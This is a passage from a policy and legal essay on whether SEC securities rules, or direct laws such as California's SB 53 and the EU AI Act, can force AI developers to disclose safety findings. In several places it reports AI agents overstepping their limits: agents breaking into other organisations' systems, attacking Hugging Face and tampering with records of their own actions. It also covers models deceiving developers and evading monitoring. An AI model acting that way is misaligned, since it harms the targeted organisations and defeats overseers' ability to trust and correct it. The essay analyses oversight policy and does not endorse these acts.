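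Altman gave a different reason in a September interview with *Fortune*. He ruled out an offering in 2026 and said that, with "everything happening with safety", it would be a bad time to go public. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that OpenAI still had to work out what safety and alignment would require and how companies and governments could cooperate. A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether Altman found them easier to talk about than present concerns.

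Some evidence supports her suspicion. By 1 December OpenAI had reduced a private fundraising round from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investors were less interested than it had expected. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company now expects to list in the first half of 2027. Weak demand, the aftermath of the July attack and real concern about safety could have contributed to the delay, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each mattered.

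### Whether staying private makes a developer safer

The case for staying private is that public shareholders punish delay. The economists John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal found in a survey published in 2005 that 78% of finance executives would give up some long-term value to report smoother earnings. If a listed developer held back a profitable model for six more months of testing, it would have to explain the lost sales to shareholders every quarter, and its share price might fall. A private developer could explain the decision to a few large investors who had expected to wait years for a return.

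OpenAI's need for money weakens this argument. A company trying to raise $20 billion from hesitant investors has strong reasons to release models quickly, whether or not it is publicly traded. Competition gives it the same incentive. Altman also did not explain which safety work a listing would prevent.

OpenAI's main legal protection for safety would still apply if the company went public. In October 2025, after a review of more than a year, Delaware's attorney general decided not to oppose the company's restructuring (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Under the terms, directors deciding questions of safety and security must consider OpenAI's mission and not its shareholders' profits. Going public might put more strain on this commitment, since many more shareholders would have a reason to challenge a costly decision.

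The opposing argument, that OpenAI stays private to hide its problems, is also overstated. OpenAI volunteered much of what is known about the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic's prospectus suggests that going public mostly makes a developer repeat what it has already published. Some who want a stricter review of OpenAI's filings also have concerns other than safety. When ten states asked the SEC in May 2026 for especially strict scrutiny, their stated concern was Altman's alleged conflicts of interest, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*.

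By waiting, OpenAI avoids strict liability under Section 11 for an incomplete account. It can decide which of its 80 or more incidents to describe, and investors who bought no shares have no claim if the description is misleading. SEC staff may already have read a draft that covers some of these incidents, but the public will not see it until OpenAI files publicly.

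## Whether the SEC could require AI safety disclosure outright

The SEC could try to close many of these gaps with a rule requiring AI developers to report safety findings, much as Item 106 does for cybersecurity. The main difficulty is that the SEC exists to protect investors, and an AI disaster could harm investors far less than it harms everyone else.

### The limit on what shareholders can lose

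Shareholders can lose the whole value of their shares but no more, because the law does not make them pay the company's debts. Take the developer worth $1 trillion, and suppose there is a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that destroys it. The expected loss to all its shareholders together is:

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion, or 0.1% of the company's value

Shareholders' expected loss would be the same $1 billion for any catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the company. The public's expected loss would be $20 billion if the event did $20 trillion of damage to the public, and $100 billion if it did $100 trillion.

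If stricter liability made the developer pay for all the harm it caused, shareholders would have to take account of accident costs up to $1 trillion. They could still ignore costs beyond that, because the company would have nothing left to pay with.

A lawyer could rely on Judge Friendly's remark about small companies and mergers to argue that a threat to the company's existence is material even if it is unlikely. But a 0.1% chance is much lower than the chance that most mergers under discussion will happen. Even if a court agreed, the developer would only have to describe the danger to the company, and it could do that in a sentence as general as Anthropic's warning about catastrophic risks.

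### Investors who own the whole market

One reply is that many investors hold shares in almost every listed company, so they would bear much of the public's loss through their other holdings. The law professor Madison Condon made this argument about climate change in 2020.

Suppose a pension fund owns 0.1% of every listed company. Its stake in the developer is worth $1 billion, and its other shares are worth $99 billion. A catastrophe destroys the developer and reduces the value of all other companies by a fifth. The fund loses:

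$1 billion + (20% × $99 billion) = $20.8 billion

At a probability of 0.1%, the fund's expected loss is $20.8 million, compared with $1 million for someone who owns only the developer's shares. The fund therefore has about 21 times as much reason to know about the danger.

The fund may also have a stronger reason to want the model released, because it owns shares in the developer's customers. If an early release made those companies 0.1% more valuable, the fund would gain $99 million, nearly five times its expected loss. On these figures, an investor who owns the whole market would accept a risk that the people exposed to it might reject.

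Share prices are also a poor measure of human harm. Covid-19 killed about 350,000 people in the United States in 2020, yet the S&P 500, after falling by about a third that spring, ended the year 16% above where it started.

The SEC does not accept the whole-market argument as a basis for its rules. Its *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) says reasonable investors share an interest in a company's performance, the pricing of its securities and the prospect of a return "from the disclosing company". Losses on an investor's other shares do not fit that description. *TSC* and *Basic* do not address whether such losses count, so a court could take a broader view.

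Some large investors want companies to disclose risks that affect the whole economy. Chemnick (2026) reports in *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures* that public pension managers asked the SEC in August 2026 to keep its climate rule, saying it would provide valuable information that is not always available otherwise. On AI, however, most of Alphabet's outside shareholders voted against all the proposals put to them in 2026.

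### What the Investor Advisory Committee recommended

The most official proposal for an AI disclosure rule comes from the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created in 2010 to advise the agency. On 4 December 2025 the committee recommended that the SEC issue guidance on AI. The vote was 14 to 2, with two abstentions, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025*.

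The committee's complaint was that companies disclose AI matters so inconsistently that investors cannot compare them, as Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains. It wanted each company to do three things, listed in The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025):

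- define what it means by "artificial intelligence";
- disclose how its board oversees the use of AI, if it does;
- report on how it uses AI and, where material, the effects on its internal operations and on consumers.

The internal effects would include layoffs caused by AI and spending on retraining, according to OnLabor's *What SEC AI Disclosure Rules Have to Do with Union Bargaining*. The draft recommendation, quoted in *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025), would have put all these disclosures under existing items of Regulation S-K, including Items 106 and 303.

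The committee had in mind companies that use AI, not the few that build the most capable models. A developer could define AI, name the board committee responsible for it and describe its internal use of coding agents without mentioning that its safeguards had failed. The D&O Diary criticised the committee for not explicitly asking companies to disclose the risks of deploying AI.

Even this modest proposal met resistance. Before the committee voted, Atkins (2025) told its members in *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* that existing rules cover AI where it is material, and that the SEC should not write a detailed requirement for every "new thing" that affects a business. Commissioner Hester Peirce objected that asking about board oversight could push companies into creating "a superfluous AI oversight function". That would be a reasonable worry at a retailer, but pushing the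 board to oversee AI would be a benefit of the rule at a developer whose agents have broken into other organisations' systems.

Atkins has not softened since. In his first speech devoted to AI, he said that disclosure "checklists" were no substitute for disclosure based on materiality, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address*. He has also spoken favourably of a "materiality overlay", which would let companies leave out immaterial information even where an item of Regulation S-K requires it (Thomson Reuters' *SEC’s Atkins Says No-Action Policy Shift Yields Few Proxy Season Disruptions*). A future AI safety item would then achieve little, because a developer could still decide that a failed test was immaterial and omit it.

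### A bill in Congress and a second prospectus

One prominent bill in Congress would require AI developers to disclose information to the Department of Energy rather than to the SEC or investors. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers of advanced AI take part in a testing programme at the department and give the department information about their systems.

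A more unusual idea is for Anthropic to file a "Public Risk Statement" in addition to its S-1. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, proposed this in *Fortune* four days after the company filed the S-1. His article, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026), argued that the prospectus covers the risks AI poses to Anthropic's shareholders but not the risks its products pose to everyone else.

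He bases the idea on a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. Its cases include people in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, and a Polish doctor whose skills declined after relying too much on an algorithm. He found one mention of overreliance on AI in Anthropic's prospectus and none of loss of skills. In the new statement, the company would have to say who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

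That last request is more specific than anything in the Advisory Committee's recommendation, and a developer could answer it without helping attackers. But Chakravorti's examples are mostly about how other organisations use AI, and Anthropic may know little about those uses. A register built from investigations, court cases and press reports also cannot include dangers that only the developer has found.

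The proposed Public Risk Statement would be voluntary, although Chakravorti connects it to the periodic statement that Anthropic owes its shareholders as a public benefit corporation. If Anthropic published a false Public Risk Statement, investors could probably sue under Rule 10b-5. People harmed by its products could not use that rule unless they had also traded its shares. Anthropic's lawyers would therefore see the document as a new source of liability that the company has no legal duty to accept.

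### The conflict-minerals rule

Congress has sometimes told the SEC to collect information for the public's benefit. In 2010 it ordered the SEC to write a rule on gold, tin, tantalum and tungsten, whose sale was funding armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). Companies that used these minerals had to investigate whether the minerals came from the DRC or its neighbours and publish what they found. *First Amendment* (2016), a case note in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that a company unable to trace its minerals had to state that its products "have not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

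The National Association of Manufacturers sued, arguing that the statement was compelled speech. The federal appeals court in Washington agreed in April 2014. It called "conflict free" a metaphor that conveys moral responsibility for the war and held that the government could not force a company to "confess blood on its hands", according to Justia's *Nat'l Assoc. of Manufacturers, et al. v. SEC, et al* (2014).

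The court reconsidered the case after another of its rulings made it easier for the government to require factual disclosures, and in August 2015 it reached the same result by two votes to one (Randolph and Srinivasan, 2015, *Natl Assoc. of Manufacturers, et al v. SEC, et al*). Judge Raymond Randolph held that the relaxed test for factual disclosures applies to advertising and labels at the point of sale, not to reports filed with the SEC. The stricter test requires the government to show that a disclosure will achieve its purpose, and he thought the SEC had offered little evidence that this one would. In dissent, Judge Sri Srinivasan compared the requirement to the many uncontroversial laws that make companies disclose facts about their products.

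The court struck down only the compulsory wording. Companies still had to investigate their minerals and report, as Beveridge & Diamond's *DC Circuit Reaffirms that Disclosure Requirement Violates First Amendment* notes. But in 2017, SEC staff said they would not recommend enforcing the most demanding part of the remaining rule.

The ruling suggests that the SEC should require companies to report facts about their AI models rather than declare whether the models are safe. A requirement to report how often a safeguard failed in a given test resembles the part of the rule that survived, while a requirement to state that a model "has not been found to be safe" resembles the part the court struck down.

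The purpose of an AI rule would also matter. Randolph stressed that the SEC had described the minerals rule as aimed at "overall social benefits" and quite different from its usual protection of investors. A court could draw the same distinction if the SEC justified an AI safety rule by the danger to the public.

### The climate rule

The SEC adopted its climate rule in March 2024, by three votes to two, without an order from Congress. The rule would have required companies to report material climate risks and their boards' oversight of those risks, and larger companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions if these were material. Opponents sued at once, and the SEC suspended the rule the next month while the cases went ahead in the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit.

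After the change of administration, the SEC voted in March 2025 to stop defending the rule. That September, the court refused to let the SEC leave the decision to the judges and put the case on hold until the agency either properly reconsidered the rule or defended it again. On 29 May 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind the rule, which has never taken effect. Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) describes a final decision as unlikely before late 2026 or early 2027.

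The SEC's reasons read like a list of objections to any future AI safety rule:

- **Congress listed what companies must disclose.** The SEC can add items only if they are comparable to those on the list, which concern a company's business and finances.
- **"Public interest" has a narrow meaning.** The statutes let the SEC require disclosure in the public interest, but the agency reads this as the public's interest in well-functioning securities markets.
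- **Major questions belong to Congress.** Under a Supreme Court doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation to decide matters of "vast economic and political significance", especially outside its expertise.
- **Disclosure can become regulation.** Asking in detail how a company manages one risk pushes it to manage that risk in a certain way, and corporate governance is a matter for the states.
- **The costs are too high.** The SEC estimates that abolishing the rule would save companies about $4.9 billion a year.

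In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure* (Atkins 2026), the SEC chairman says every disclosure duty must be within the agency's authority, be guided by materiality, avoid dictating how companies behave, and bring benefits that justify its cost.

These are the current SEC's views, and no court has ruled on them in the climate case. DLA Piper (2026) points out that investors could challenge the abolition as arbitrary or as contrary to the SEC's duty to protect them. But if a later SEC wrote an AI safety rule, its opponents would quote the agency's 2026 document against it.

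### How an AI safety rule would fare

A rule for AI developers could avoid some of these objections. The climate rule covered almost every listed company, while a safety rule could apply only to the few that train the most capable models. Those developers already test their models, so the cost of reporting the results would be small by comparison. The behavior of a developer's main product is also much closer to its "business" than a retailer's emissions are.

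The SEC acknowledges that it has sometimes tailored disclosure to the risks of a particular industry. Item 106 is also a useful precedent, because the SEC wrote it for a single kind of risk without a specific order from Congress.

Other objections would be harder to answer. SEC staff are not experts in testing AI models. AI policy is politically contested, so a court might well treat a broad rule as a major question. And if the SEC asked companies who can stop a model's release, they would say the SEC was telling them how to run their laboratories.

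The SEC would also have to choose how to justify the rule. If it relied on investors' losses, the rule would have the best chance in court, but opponents could reply, as Atkins does, that the existing items already cover material risks. If it relied on harm to the public, the rule could cover dangers that the existing items miss, but the SEC would be claiming a power it now says it lacks. Congress could give the SEC clear authority by ordering the rule, as it did for conflict minerals, but courts could still find that the rule compels speech in violation of the First Amendment.

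### Laws that require safety disclosure directly

California, New York and the European Union regulate companies as AI developers, so their requirements don't depend on what investors need to know. OpenAI has the same duties under these laws as Anthropic or Google.

| Law | In force on 5 December 2026? | Who must report | What, and to whom | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | Developers of the most computationally expensive models, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | To the public: a safety framework and a report on each new model. To the state: serious incidents and summaries of risk assessments for models used internally | $1 million per violation |
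| New York's RAISE Act | No, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers, with more than $500 million in annual revenue | To the public: a safety framework. To the state: safety incidents, within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose AI | Yes, since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Companies that offer such models in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful | To the EU's AI Office: technical documents on request and, for the most powerful models, serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

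SB 53 would require disclosure of some findings that securities law can miss. For example, a developer that discovers before release that its model can break into a well-defended network does not have to file an 8-K. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a report when it releases a model, including the results of its catastrophic risk assessments. This requirement applies whether or not investors would care about the results.

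The law is weaker on incidents. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025)). But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to the National Law Review. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer and subverts its controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face injured nobody, but some tampered with records of their own actions, so OpenAI might have had to report them as deceptive. Most of OpenAI's 80 or more alleged losses of control could well fall outside the definition.

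California's legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025), a committee analysis, records that they limited some incident categories to cases of actual harm, excused false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the risk assessments for internally used models from the public reports, and developers instead send confidential summaries to the state.

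The public does not see the incident reports either. They are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), though officials can share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. The state must begin publishing anonymised annual summaries by 1 January 2027. These will show something about the kinds of incident that occur, but investors and customers will not be able to tell which developers had them.

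The EU also keeps most of what it receives confidential, but it can impose much larger fines. For a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion, the maximum is:

3% × $40 billion = $1.2 billion

That is 1,200 times California's maximum for a single violation. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, companies have two to 15 days to make a first report of a serious incident, depending on the harm.

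Laws of this kind can also face First Amendment challenges. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. SB 53 mainly requires disclosures about tests and procedures, which are less a matter of opinion, but a developer could still object to having to describe its products as potentially catastrophic.

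### Whether to use securities law at all

The best evidence in favour of a securities rule comes from mining. Since 2010, listed mining companies have had to report safety violations and deaths at their US mines in their SEC filings. They must also file an 8-K within four business days if inspectors issue an imminent-danger order. The government already published the inspectors' records online, so investors seemed to gain little.

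Yet the accounting researcher Hans Christensen and three colleagues found in 2017 that the requirement reduced citations for safety violations by 11% and injuries by 13%, compared with mines that listed companies did not own. Labour productivity also fell slightly. Disclosing known problems to investors apparently made managers deal with them. This is a reason not to dismiss Anthropic's prospectus as mere repetition. However, mining companies report figures that inspectors collect in a standard way, and AI has no equivalent.

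SEC filings have other advantages. They are public and name the developer, unlike an incident report to California, and liability for a false registration statement can far exceed SB 53's maximum fine.

The SEC's lack of AI expertise is a weaker objection to requiring safety disclosure than it seems, because the SEC can rely on experts outside its staff. It makes mining companies base their published estimates of ore deposits on the work of a "qualified person", and it could similarly ask AI developers for the findings of an outside evaluator.

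The strongest objection is that a securities rule would mostly miss private companies. It would not cover OpenAI's unpublished incidents until the company listed, and it would give OpenAI one more reason to delay listing. That would work against Atkins's wish to attract more companies to the stock market. A company can also give a regulator the details of an unrepaired weakness in confidence, which a public filing does not allow.

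Doubts about using securities law for social purposes predate the present SEC. Mary Jo White, whom President Obama appointed to lead the agency, said in 2013 that she shared the aims of the mine-safety and conflict-minerals rules but questioned using the SEC's disclosure powers to pursue them. Her objection would apply to an AI safety rule meant to protect the public, but it has less force against a narrow rule for developers whose revenue depends on customers trusting their models.

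The direct laws can also make existing securities rules more effective. Suppose a listed developer tells California in March that one of its models evaded monitoring and increased the risk of a catastrophe, then warns investors in its April 10-Q that its models "could" do this. If the incident later became public and an investor lawsuit survived a motion to dismiss, the investors could demand the developer's copy of its report to the state as dated evidence of what the company knew.
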